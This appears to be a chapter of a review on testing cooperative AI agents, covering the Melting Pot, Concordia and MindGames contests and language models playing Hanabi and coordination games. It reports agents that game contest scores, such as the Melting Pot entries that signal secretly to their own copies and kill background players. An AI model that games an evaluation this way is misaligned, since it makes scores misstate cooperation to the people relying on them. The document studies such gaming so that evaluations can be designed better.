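When two kitchens look like mirror images but require different roles, even a sound agent has to change its plan to move from one to the other. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) chose such pairs from OvercookedV2 for *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, which tested agents designed to adapt to a partner from the record of earlier games. Two types of agent trained in a kitchen called "cramped up" averaged 0.8 and 0.6 points in "cramped down", where a random agent averaged 4.3. With the most capable scripted partner, the random agent scored 17.9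 and the trained ones 3.3 and 2.3, so the trained agents were evidently getting in the way. In a separate test with new partners in familiar kitchens, the two types averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, against 7.4 for random play. Agents that did little or no better than random play in familiar kitchens have little skill to lose in a new one, so testing an agent in a mirrored kitchen is worthwhile only if it has first done well in the original.

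## Keeping test scenarios hidden: the Melting Pot and Concordia contests

A test with new partners or a new kitchen loses its value once developers have tuned their agents to it. The safest arrangement is for someone other than the developers to keep the test, as the organisers of the Hanabi challenge do with their human proxies. The 2023 Melting Pot contest and the 2024 Concordia contest did this with whole collections of scenarios. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the final test used hidden ones. Both groups of organisers still suspected afterwards that entrants had overfitted.

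### The Melting Pot contest

Over 600 people in more than 100 teams took part in the first contest, according to Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*. The organisers chose four substrates that call for different kinds of cooperation:

| Substrate | Players | The problem | Public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Settling on one colour of berry when players have different favourites | 3 |
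| Clean Up | 7 | Apples need a clean river, but cleaning it takes time away from eating them | 9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect resources that commit them to cooperating or defecting, then meet one another | 6 |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players claim walls for income and can kill their neighbours | 4 |

Each team submitted a population of agents for every substrate. The organisers used Melting Pot's usual focal score, on which the best baseline agent gets 1.

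For the 22 public scenarios, the teams had the background players' code and could use it however they liked. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, they could practise with players who cooperate until someone defects against them once, then defect in every later encounter. The 51 hidden scenarios reused the same components. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains that the hidden scenarios varied the number of focal players, whether those players were in the majority, and the mix of background players.

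The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Games per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization, 10 days | 12 of the 51 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the final phase, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best of them counted. Teams could not submit anything new.

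In most scenarios, the top of the original scale was the exploiter, which trains directly on the test scenario, according to *Evaluation Score Update*, a notice from the contest's host, AIcrowd. Beating that baseline was therefore a real achievement. But an exploiter trains only to raise its own reward, so a team could beat it without being any more cooperative.

### How the winning agents recognised each other

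The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for its agents in each substrate instead of training them. It watched how the agents did in various scenarios and fixed whatever went wrong. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because the games' rules were fairly easy to understand.

In Territory, each of the team's agents starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed pattern. If a neighbour does not do the same, the agent treats it as a background player. When two agents meet later, they fire the beam as a greeting. There are only eight other players to greet, so any player that fires it more than eight times must be a background player. The agents stay out of the background players' firing range and exploit the delay before an opponent can fire again.

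The team's Clean Up agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others at the wall pick apples for the rest of the game. One cleaner leaves the river after seeing at least two other players in the water, and the other after seeing three. In one scenario, the background players clean only if someone else starts. The organisers saw focal agents start cleaning in that scenario, then leave to eat apples while the background players kept cleaning.

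At least one other leading team had the same idea. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team rookie wanted its agents to turn themselves blue, an unpopular colour, so they could recognise each other. A mix-up between the codes for red and blue spoiled the plan, and the team noticed only on the last day.

These greetings are private conventions, and they are useful here because strangers don't know them. Keeping the scenarios secret does not help, because the trick works with any background player who does not know the signal. The team needed to know only how the organisers would calculate the score and that several copies of its agent would play together, both of which were public.

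Trivedi and colleagues say they did not expect this, because they had assumed that entrants would train their agents by reinforcement learning and that such agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players. They concluded that hand-written policies overfitted to the focal players' reward more than trained ones did.

### What happened to the background players

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they measured as the total reward of all players. The contest score counted only the focal players' rewards. The organisers chose scenarios where an agent could benefit both itself and others, but it could often do well without helping anyone else.

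Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players with low rewards. The problem was worst among the hand-written policies. In Territory, for example, two focal agents share the map with one background player. The focal agents kill that player and then divide the territory peacefully.

Suppose, for illustration, that all three agents would earn 10 each by sharing, and that the two focal agents earn 14 each after the killing. The contest score goes up because the focal agents' average rises, although the total for all three falls from 30 to 28. Anyone who saw only the score would think cooperation had improved.

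Another of the organisers' lessons was to use several measures of social welfare. The simplest one to add is the average reward of the background players. Some scenarios give every player low rewards, so this average needs a comparison. A tester can run the same scenario with a baseline agent in the focal seats and report how much better or worse off the background players are with the new agent.

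A lower reward for the background players is not always a bad sign. In one public Territory scenario, the focal players visit a population of aggressors, and an agent that defends itself there will reduce the aggressors' reward. Adding all rewards together is also flawed, because an agent could raise the total by letting others take everything. Publishing the focal and background averages side by side for each scenario is therefore better than merging them into one score.

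### Winning in two substrates out of four

The two top teams ranked highest because of their scores in a few substrates, and did very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams by substrate would have prevented this. They also suspected that the hidden scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended, and recommended more varied scenarios for future contests.

Suppose one team scores 2.5 in two substrates and 0 in the other two, while a second team scores 1.1 in all four. The first team wins on average score, 1.25 to 1.1, even though its agents fail in half of the substrates. If the organisers instead ranked the teams within each substrate and averaged the ranks, a large margin in one substrate would count no more than a narrow win. Publishing each team's lowest substrate score would reveal the failure under either system.

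The ranking did not depend on a few lucky games. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the top twelve teams hardly overlapped, and the order held when the organisers dropped the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of the games, although the scores moved closer together. But these checks cannot show whether the order would hold in other scenarios.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked more closely at where the points came from. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the social skills it seemed to require, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels to model each entry's score in scenario $i$. The expected score is

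$$\Lambda_i=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho+\delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big]$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario requires skill $j$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta_j$ is the entry's estimated ability in that skill, and $\rho$ is its "base chance", which applies wherever a skill is not required. Because the terms multiply, high ability in one skill cannot fully make up for low ability in another.

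The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, but some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing well with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

Problems with the labels make this evidence weaker than the equation makes it look. There were 16 labels at first, but some always occurred together, and the researchers also dropped every label associated with higher scores instead of lower ones. Several of the remaining skills came up in only a few scenarios. The model also leaves out the substrate, so the estimate for a skill that matters mostly in Clean Up partly measures how well the entry plays Clean Up. A high base chance may reflect only general competence, such as finding berries quickly. The analysis is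 most convincing as support for what the organisers saw in the recordings.

### Ten days of feedback

During the practice phase, teams received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could change their agents in response. The final result was based on 51 scenarios, including those 12, so only 39 were entirely new to the contest.

A rough calculation shows how this can raise a score. Suppose a team submits twice a day for ten days, and its 20 versions are equally good over all possible scenarios. By chance, some will suit these 12 scenarios better than others, and the best will score on average 1.87 standard deviations above its true level on them. If the team chooses that version for the final, where the 12 are among 51 scenarios, its final score will be too high by 12/51 of 1.87, or 0.44 standard deviations.

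Counting only the best of three entries has a similar effect, even though the teams got no feedback from the other 39 scenarios. If a team's three final entries are equally good in general, the best will on average score 0.85 standard deviations above its true level on the 51 scenarios. This comes to about 0.41 on the scale used above, because averages over 51 scenarios vary less than averages over 12. The team Marlshmallows submitted one version of its Allelopathic Harvest agents that preferred red berries and another that preferred green. It did not need to know which colour suited the hidden scenarios, because only its best entry would count.

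These figures assume that the versions differ only by luck, so they show the size of the risk, not what happened. Every team also had the same opportunities, which makes the ranking more reliable than the scores. The published results don't show that feedback decided the contest. The organisers could have avoided the doubt by leaving the 12 practice scenarios out of the final.

### The Concordia contest

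The organisers of the 2024 contest, many of whom had worked on the first, replaced the small grid worlds with stories told in text. Smith and colleagues describe five settings:

| Setting | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk with other contestants, then choose moves in short games such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Pub Coordination | Get together with friends who prefer different pubs, any of which may be closed |
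| Haggling | Agree on the price of fruit over several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to join a strike or keep earning wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages and keep the villagers' support |

Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. This prevented richer teams from winning by using a more powerful model. But the results only cover ways of directing one weak model from 2024, and today's models might do much better in the same settings.

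During development, a team could submit one agent every 24 hours and see its score on the public scenarios. The 197 participants made 878 submission attempts. The final evaluation, which 25 teams entered, used 14 hidden scenarios with different times, places, numbers of players and background players.

The agents' mean score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scenarios varied widely in difficulty. The average agent scored close to 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most.

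Only five agents did clearly better than a ready-made baseline called the rational agent. An earlier summary from the organisers, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), reports that 15 of the 25 submissions beat the highest baseline. Both counts can be right, because 15 entries placed above the rational agent in the final ranking, but most of their leads were too small to rule out chance.

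The organisers then let five of the leading entries and the baseline rational agent play one another. MegaMind, which had come first on the hidden scenarios, finished last of the six on the same rating system. It came fourth under three other ways of counting the results. The agent that had come fourth on the hidden scenarios won under all four methods. So even a hidden test with the organisers' own background players did not predict which agent would do best with other strong entrants.

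Some Concordia agents also tried to recognise their own copies. Secret AIgent had a mechanism for detecting clones and cooperating with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy when copies seemed to be present. They finished 20th and 23rd among the 26 ranked agents. The Concordia organisers had tried to design scenarios where selfish play would usually lower an agent's own score, which may have made such tricks less useful. The two agents may also have simply been weak, since a 9-billion-parameter model can easily fail to follow a plan.

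### Overfitting or harder scenarios?

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to particular scenarios, and that the low final scores therefore do not necessarily show the limit of how well language models can cooperate.

This suspicion is reasonable, because entrants had weeks of daily feedback, and 16 of 20 surveyed teams said they used submissions to find faults in their agents. Teams watched the public leaderboard closely, and many tried to guess the leaders' methods from their agents' names. A few teams chose obscure names to prevent this. Leaderboard scores also varied a lot, so a team's best development score was probably partly luck. Some of that luck would disappear in any new test, even if the team had changed nothing in response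 to its scores.

But the hidden scenarios also differed in ways that could make them harder. In development, all the background players were inclined to cooperate. In the final, the organisers added some who were not, to see whether agents could cope without an opportunity for mutual gain. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, so some development scores may come from a different model. The average score also varied so much between scenarios that a set of only 14 could easily be harder than the public set by chance.

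The rational agent could help separate these explanations, because nobody tuned it to the contest. Let $A$ be a tuned agent's score and $B$ the baseline's, on the public and the hidden scenarios:

$$\text{lost advantage}=(A_{\text{public}}-B_{\text{public}})-(A_{\text{hidden}}-B_{\text{hidden}})$$

Suppose a tuned agent's score falls from 0.65 to 0.43 on the hidden scenarios, and an untuned baseline's score falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The baseline's loss of 0.10 suggests that the hidden scenarios were harder. The agent lost 0.22, and the remaining 0.12 is the part of its advantage over the baseline that did not carry over. All scores would have to come from the same language model. Even then, very hard scenarios can push good and bad agents' scores together, which shrinks the advantage without any overfitting.

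Few agents clearly beat the baseline on the hidden scenarios, which fits the overfitting explanation because the baseline faced the same difficulties. But the argument is incomplete without knowing how far ahead of the baseline the agents were during development. Overfitting and harder scenarios probably both contributed to the drop, and participants' recollections of their scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

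The two contests show a trade-off in designing hidden tests. If the organisers randomly split one pool of scenarios into public and hidden sets, the two should be about equally hard, so a large drop in score on the hidden set points to overfitting. But the hidden scenarios will then resemble the public ones, as they did in the Melting Pot contest, and a high score shows little about unfamiliar situations. If the organisers deliberately make the hidden scenarios different, they test a broader claim but cannot tell why scores fell. With enough scenarios, they can do both by hiding a random part of the original pool and a second set with new features. A drop on the first hidden set would suggest overfitting, and a further drop on the second would show how the agents handle change.

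### Replacing scenarios with other entrants

Another solution is to have entrants play each other, so there are no scenarios to leak. MindGames, a 2025 contest for language-model agents, did this in four text games. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026) report in *MINDGAMES* that 76 teams submitted 944 agents. In the first stage, teams could keep improving their agents while playing on an open ladder. They then had to freeze their agents, and the organisers reset all ratings before the final stage. A team might have met earlier versions of its opponents on the ladder, but it could not adjust its agent during the final.

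In this kind of contest, an agent's rating also depends on how often its opponents blunder. In the game Secret Mafia, two of six players secretly belong to the mafia, and the others try to find them. The leading agent in the division for small models broke a rule or made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent did so in 129. In 61 games, an opponent's error led to a forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual eight to twelve, which left little time for deception or detective work. The organisers concluded that the Mafia ranking mainly reflected which agents survived other agents' errors.

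The ranking was easier to interpret in Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among battlefields and only 8.5 per cent of games contained an error. The organisers propose treating a high rank as better evidence of avoiding errors than of strategic skill if more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and games that break off typically end before half their normal length.

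Agents still overfitted during training when their opponents were unknown. One team reported that its agents had overspecialised in particular ways of dividing the troops in Colonel Blotto and always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Such agents can still do well in a tournament if the other finalists play similarly.

The organisers have since published a fixed set of leading agents, so developers can compare new agents with the 2025 entrants without a live contest. But developers can now also train against these agents as much as they like, which makes a high score with them similar to a high score on Melting Pot's public scenarios.

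### Choices for the next hidden test

A limit on submissions is most useful when the scores come from hidden scenarios. Concordia's limit of one a day allowed each team more than forty scores during development, but these came from public scenarios that the teams could also run themselves. Each score on hidden scenarios reveals a little information that teams can't get anywhere else. Organisers who want to give feedback from hidden scenarios should use a separate set and keep the final set for a single run. Each team should also name one final entry in advance. If organisers allow three, they can report the best result alongside either the average or the result of the team's first choice.

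The scoring rule needs as much scrutiny as the scenarios. Before the contest opens, the organisers can ask someone to write the most selfish agent they can and see how well it scores. A few scripted rules would have revealed the problem in Territory. The organisers could also forbid secret signals, but such a ban is hard to word. The rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2023* page for another contest, the Neural MMO Challenge, forbade entrants to write code that forms alliances with other participants' agents. That wording would not cover Marlshmallows' agents, which formed alliances only with their own copies, and cooperation among copies is part of what Melting Pot tests. A technical remedy is to add games where the focal players come from different teams, so that a private greeting no longer identifies every ally.

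Organisers should also settle the scoring scale and the model before anyone submits. During the contest, AIcrowd changed how it rescaled the Melting Pot scores and told entrants it did not expect much effect on the ranking. But the change affected only some scenarios, and stretching or shrinking the scores in one scenario alters its weight in the average, so two teams with different strengths could swap places even if neither changed its agents.

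Finally, organisers have to retire hidden scenarios after use. The Melting Pot organisers said they would publish their 51 scenarios, and Smith and colleagues have published the code and scenarios from the Concordia contest. Publishing them lets others check the results and practise, but the next contest then needs new ones. Google DeepMind released a second version of Concordia after the contest, as reported in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*, but the old scenarios are still a public test when run on the new version. The maintainers of Melting Pot say on PyPI's *dm-meltingpot* page that they plan to add more scenarios, though there appears to have been no major new version since 2022. A developer who reports a high score on either contest's published scenarios should say whether the agent, or anyone who worked on it, had access to them.

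## Testing language models as teammates

Hidden scenarios are new to an agent trained only by playing the game, but may be less new to a general language model. Even if the model has never played Hanabi or Overcooked, its training text probably included the rules, the H-Group conventions and papers about the benchmarks. Keeping the final test on a private server stops developers from tuning to it, but doesn't remove the model's knowledge from the training text.

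The score also depends on the prompt and the surrounding code, or scaffold. The prompt gives the model its instructions and the state of the game, while the scaffold stores notes, checks moves and controls what the model sees. (The Concordia contest compared only scaffolds, since every entrant had to use the same model.) A result for "GPT-5.2 in Hanabi" is therefore a result for one combination of model, prompt and scaffold.

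A language model can choose every move itself or write a program in advance that plays without further help. Testing programs takes much less computation, and Chirra and colleagues played 1,024 games with every pair. A game of Hanabi usually takes at least 60 turns, and a model that plays directly has to answer a prompt on each of its turns, so studies of direct play tend to be small.

### Frontier models in late 2026

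The programs that beat earlier methods in OvercookedV2 also did well in Yokai. In a nine-card version where players must remember what they have seen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 points in cross-play and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 6.5. Earlier learning methods scored close to zero, and pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

Chirra and colleagues also measured how much the scaffold contributed. They had three models write programs for ten games in a single reply, then with coding tools but no test games, and finally with the chance to revise after test games. The revised programs had higher cross-play scores than the first attempts with tools in all 30 comparisons, and higher scores than the single-reply programs in 25. The first attempts with tools often scored lower than the single-reply programs. In the wide Test-Time Protocol kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 185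 when written in a single reply, 36 at the first attempt with tools, and 177 after revision.

The choice of model matters just as much. After revision, programs written by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 67 in that kitchen in self-play but only 4 in cross-play.

A description of human conventions had very different effects on different models. These are average scores in two-player Hanabi, with and without a written description of the basic ("Level 1") H-Group conventions in the instructions:

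| Model that wrote the program | Human-trained bots, without | Human-trained bots, with | Will-Hanabi, without | Will-Hanabi, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.88 | 1.36 | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.68 | 8.88 | 7.13 | 10.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.08 | 13.51 | 6.02 | 12.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.53 | 16.92 | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.60 | 17.75 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.02 | 17.87 | 12.09 | 19.98 |
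| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 18.17 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

For the four strongest models, the description added between 5 and 11 points with Will-Hanabi, which follows exactly the conventions described. With the bots trained on human games, it changed these models' scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction. One possible reason is that the description covers only part of what those bots do, since people mix the basic conventions with others, as Dizdarević and colleagues point out. GPT-5.6 Luna could not turn the description into a working program. Its programs' scores fell from 13.82 points to 1.54 even when they played with copies of themselves.

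### Failures in much simpler games

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion with small games and mostly older models. One of their tests was the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice has to tell Bob which animal she sees. In their version, showing Bob the animal takes 5 points off the score, so a careful pair earns 5. GPT-5.2, choosing moves directly and playing with a copy of itself, averaged 4.50. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, and more than half of its games ended with zero or fewer points.

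Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with its own copy, but it did badly with other developers' models. In one recorded game, it correctly found no reason to prefer either code, but still used "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" as the natural signal for a dog. If Gemini had been tested only with itself, it would have looked like a perfect teammate.

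When the models wrote programs instead, they often based their code on alphabetical order. Some matched the first animal, the cat, with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched the cat with "off". The order also depends on the language, since in German "dog" (*Hund*) comes before "cat" (*Katze*).

Two researchers worked on both studies, whose results conflict less than they seem to. OvercookedV2's Grounded Coordination kitchens offer the same choice as the cat-and-dog game, between a private signal and a button that deducts points. In the simple kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's revised programs averaged 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play, so this newer model can avoid private codes when it has time to test its program. But newer models are not always better. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, playing directly, chose to show the animal far less often than the older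 GPT-5.2. They also found that more reasoning helped some models but made others more likely to assume a shared code that did not exist.

### Seventeen models and three ways to prompt them

The largest study of direct play in Hanabi is from January 2026. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 in teams of two to five. Except in one experiment, every seat in a team had the same model, so the main scores are self-play scores. Each model played the same ten deals at each team size, 40 games in all, under at least two of three set-ups:

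- **Watson** gives the model the state of the game and what each player has learned directly from hints.
- **Sherlock** adds a list of every colour and rank that each card could still be, general advice on strategy, and an instruction to work out probabilities before moving.
- **Mycroft** takes most of this help away. The model has to work out what the other players know and keep its own notes from turn to turn.

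With the Watson prompt, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25, while most other models averaged below 10. The Sherlock prompt raised the best averages to between 15 and 18, about the lower quartile of scores in the 80,699 human games the researchers collected.

The extra help from Sherlock added 4.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.6 for o4-mini. It lowered the scores of eight of the nine non-reasoning models, including Grok-3 by 3.9 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 4.1. The researchers found that simple rules such as "always play the safe move" worked better for these models than instructions to calculate probabilities.

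The ranking of the models also changed with the prompt. With Watson, o3 led in teams of two, three and four, and DeepSeek-R1 led in teams of five. With Sherlock, Grok-3-mini led in teams of three and four and was within half a point of the best in teams of two and five. From Sherlock to Mycroft, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points and Grok-3-mini's by 2.1, while the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each fell by about 3.7. With ten games per team size, many of the smaller differences could be chance, but a ranking under one prompt clearly does not hold for another.

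Grok-3-mini may also have had an advantage, because Ramesh and colleagues used it to choose the prompt. They compared versions on repeated runs of a single five-player deal, and the Sherlock version did best. A prompt chosen this way may suit Grok-3-mini better than it suits the other models. The deal they used was also one of the ten in the main test, but it makes up only a small part of the results.

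The scores also reflect bookkeeping as well as cooperation. A player who forgets which card a hint touched will lose points even if its partner understands it perfectly. When another language model graded the notes players kept in Mycroft, o4-mini scored 0.25 out of 1 and Grok-3-mini scored 0.46.

In the one experiment with mixed teams, one Grok-3-mini joined one to four copies of o4-mini under the Mycroft set-up. The average score fell between those of the two same-model teams. This suggests that neither model depended much on a private code, unlike many agents trained by self-play. But the experiment tested only one pair of models, and the scoring rule could hide some breakdowns because teams that lost all their lives kept the points already earned.

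### Better at cooperation, or better at Hanabi?

Ramesh and colleagues then fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on Hanabi data. Training it to copy moves from games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21 per cent. Reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples from o3's games, with a language model's ratings of the possible moves, raised its average score much more, from about 4.8 to 12.3 with the Sherlock prompt and from about 1.7 to 8.3 with the Mycroft prompt. The resulting model scored about 3 points below o4-mini, a much stronger model.

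For each team size, the fine-tuned model played five deals that were not in its training data, so it had not memorised the cards. But the rules and prompt format were the same as in training, and its teammates were copies of itself. The version that learned by imitation had also picked up specific Hanabi habits, such as giving hints about 1s early and then playing those cards.

To see whether the reinforcement learning had taught anything more general, the researchers gave the model four other tests:

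| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run (games won) | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second run (games won) | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions about events in very long texts (correct) | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions (solved within ten attempts) | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Competition mathematics (solved within ten attempts) | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Only the guessing game involves a team. Ten agents each propose a number without seeing the others' proposals or knowing how many others there are, and the sum must match a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. With 200 games per run, gains of 11 and 12 percentage points are unlikely to be luck.

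The training carried over to something outside Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues describe the gain in the guessing game as better cooperation, but it could equally come from reacting more steadily to feedback or keeping better track of earlier rounds. The improvement on long texts fits the latter. Because all ten agents ran the same model, the game does not test cooperation with strangers. A more direct test would compare team scores when the original and the fine-tuned model each take the same seat beside models whose games were not in the training data.

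### One model, very different scores

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in five-player games in October 2025, with 30 to 50 games per model and apparently the same model in every seat. For each hint, the player giving it had to write down the reason and predict how the recipient would interpret it. The recipient had to write down what it took the hint to mean. Another language model then graded how well these statements matched.

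Models whose recipients understood the hints better also scored higher (a correlation of 0.76). Scores correlated less strongly (0.58) with how well the recipient's reading was predicted. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting one. But with 14 models, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance, and more capable models may simply do better at both the game and the written statements.

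DeepSeek-R1 had the highest game score, 30 on a 100-point scale, or 7.5 out of 25. The same model appears in two other studies:

| Study | Players | Partners | Prompt | Mean score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | 2 | Own copies | Simple | 14.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | 5 | Own copies | Explain every hint | 7.5 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | 2 | Human proxies | No conventions | 5.43 |
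| Dizdarević and colleagues | 2 | Human proxies | Conventions described | 9.91 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | 3 | Human proxies | No conventions | 14.38 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | 3 | Human proxies | Conventions described | 14.62 |

Ramesh and colleagues cite another benchmark, SPIN-Bench, where DeepSeek-R1 scored only 6 in two-player Hanabi. None of these numbers is DeepSeek-R1's definitive Hanabi score. The scoring rules also differ. Dizdarević and colleagues gave zero to any team that lost all its lives, and the median score was zero in both of their two-player conditions, so at least half of the games scored nothing. Many of those games would have earned points under the more generous rule, which keeps the points scored before the last life is lost.

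The human-proxy results date from early 2025 and come from 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents on that leaderboard. Describing the conventions probably helped in the two-player games, because the improvement would be about two and a half times its standard error even if scores varied as much as the 25-point scale allows. The difference of 0.24 in the three-player games could easily be due to chance. Both three-player averages were higher than any other entrant's, but they were less than a point above the next best, and off-belief learning, the strongest two-player agent, did not take part.

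### Checking what the model has already read

A tester can start by asking the model to recall details of the benchmark. When Chirra and colleagues did this for OvercookedV2, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 could name all six kitchens, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could name none. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both wrote strong programs, so being able to name the kitchens does not seem to have been necessary. But a model that fails to recall something on request may still have been trained on it.

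Recalling a fact and using it are also different skills. The four models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points when asked about the basic H-Group conventions, but got only 42 to 75 per cent right when they had to apply them to example positions.

The next check is to change the names but keep the rules and rewards the same. An agent that understands the game should play the same way. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models became more likely to show Bob the animal. When they translated the game into German, the small model Qwen3-14B became more likely to give up and take the single guaranteed point. Neither change affected the rewards, so the models were responding partly to the words. A tougher version would give each partner a different set of names, so no code based on the words could work.

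Renaming the parts of a game as distinctive as Hanabi will not disguise it, so the tester should change some rules too. Hayler and colleagues used a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life, and found that many failures came from players assuming different conventions. In Overcooked, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses the five kitchens from 2019, which hundreds of papers discuss. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses a variant in which the cooks make burritos, with chopping, grilling and a list of orders. Chirra and colleagues designed two new kitchens. Results from a new kitchen or recipe are better evidence than results from a renamed one, but the tester also needs to run a baseline agent in both the old and new versions to see whether the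 new one is harder.

### Changing the conventions and the partners

If a model plays well with partners who follow a known convention, it may have read about that convention or worked it out from their play. Testing the model with and without a written description helps distinguish these explanations. Chirra and colleagues ran this test on the finesse, a convention in which a hint about one card tells another player to play a different one. In three-player games without a description, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the required hint in 0.35 per cent of the situations that allowed a finesse, and never completed one. With the description, they gave the hint in 43 per cent and completed the play in 32 per cent. The low rate without a description is not a failing, because a finesse is a bad idea with a partner who has not agreed to use it.

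The tester can also invent a convention, for example by reversing which card a hint refers to, and write a simple partner program that follows it. The invented convention cannot be in the model's training data, so a good score would show that the model can follow a new agreement. If the model keeps using the published convention instead, it is probably relying on what it memorized in training.

Partners should come from different developers. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by different models in all their games, and the combination of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tended to do best. Models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text, so adding partners that are not language models is worthwhile. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) did this in Overcooked, with a simple planning program and an agent from population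 training.

A model's behaviour also depends on what it is told about its partner in the prompt. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical copy of itself, the share of cases in which it showed the animal fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent. In the other cases it always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Every model in a comparison should therefore get the same information about its partner, and that information should be true.

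### Fixing and reporting the prompt

A sensible instruction can help in one game and hurt in another. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text telling models to avoid arbitrary conventions and roles. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast earned the safe 5 points in every cat-and-dog game. But in a ten-round game where partners had time to agree on a signal, the average score fell from 83 to 50 for GPT-5.2 and from 96 to 50 for Grok, because both kept spending points on the safe option. A tester who tried only the first game would have recommended the instruction.

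Prompts therefore need the same separation between development and testing as trained agents. Testers can try any number of prompts on practice deals, kitchens and partners. They then have to choose one and freeze it, along with the scaffold and model version, before running the final test on material they didn't use to make the choice. The Hanabi proxy challenge encourages this by requiring registration and allowing only one run.

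If a tester freezes one exact wording of a prompt, the result may depend on incidental details of the phrasing. The tester can instead freeze several wordings and report the score for each as well as the average. Chirra and colleagues similarly reworded their prompt for each run.

Ramesh and colleagues published their final prompt in full, which lets others repeat the test. But a final prompt doesn't show how many others the tester tried first, so a complete report lists every prompt, including those that failed, with its score and the games used to compare them. It also states the reasoning setting, the rule for lost lives and how the scaffold handles an invalid answer. Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes proposed illegal moves and that Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models sometimes answered in the wrong format. They advise asking again until the model gives a valid answer. That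 is reasonable if the test is meant to measure only cooperation, but someone deciding whether to use the agent also needs to know how often it had to be asked again.

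## How many layouts, partners and training runs a conclusion needs

Freezing the agent or the prompt before the final test stops developers from tuning it to that test, but the result still depends on which kitchens, partners and training runs the test happened to include. Playing more games hardly reduces that dependence. The cross-play test by Gessler and colleagues used five kitchens, and another 5,000 games per pair would not have shown how the agents perform in a sixth.

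### Five kitchens, one average

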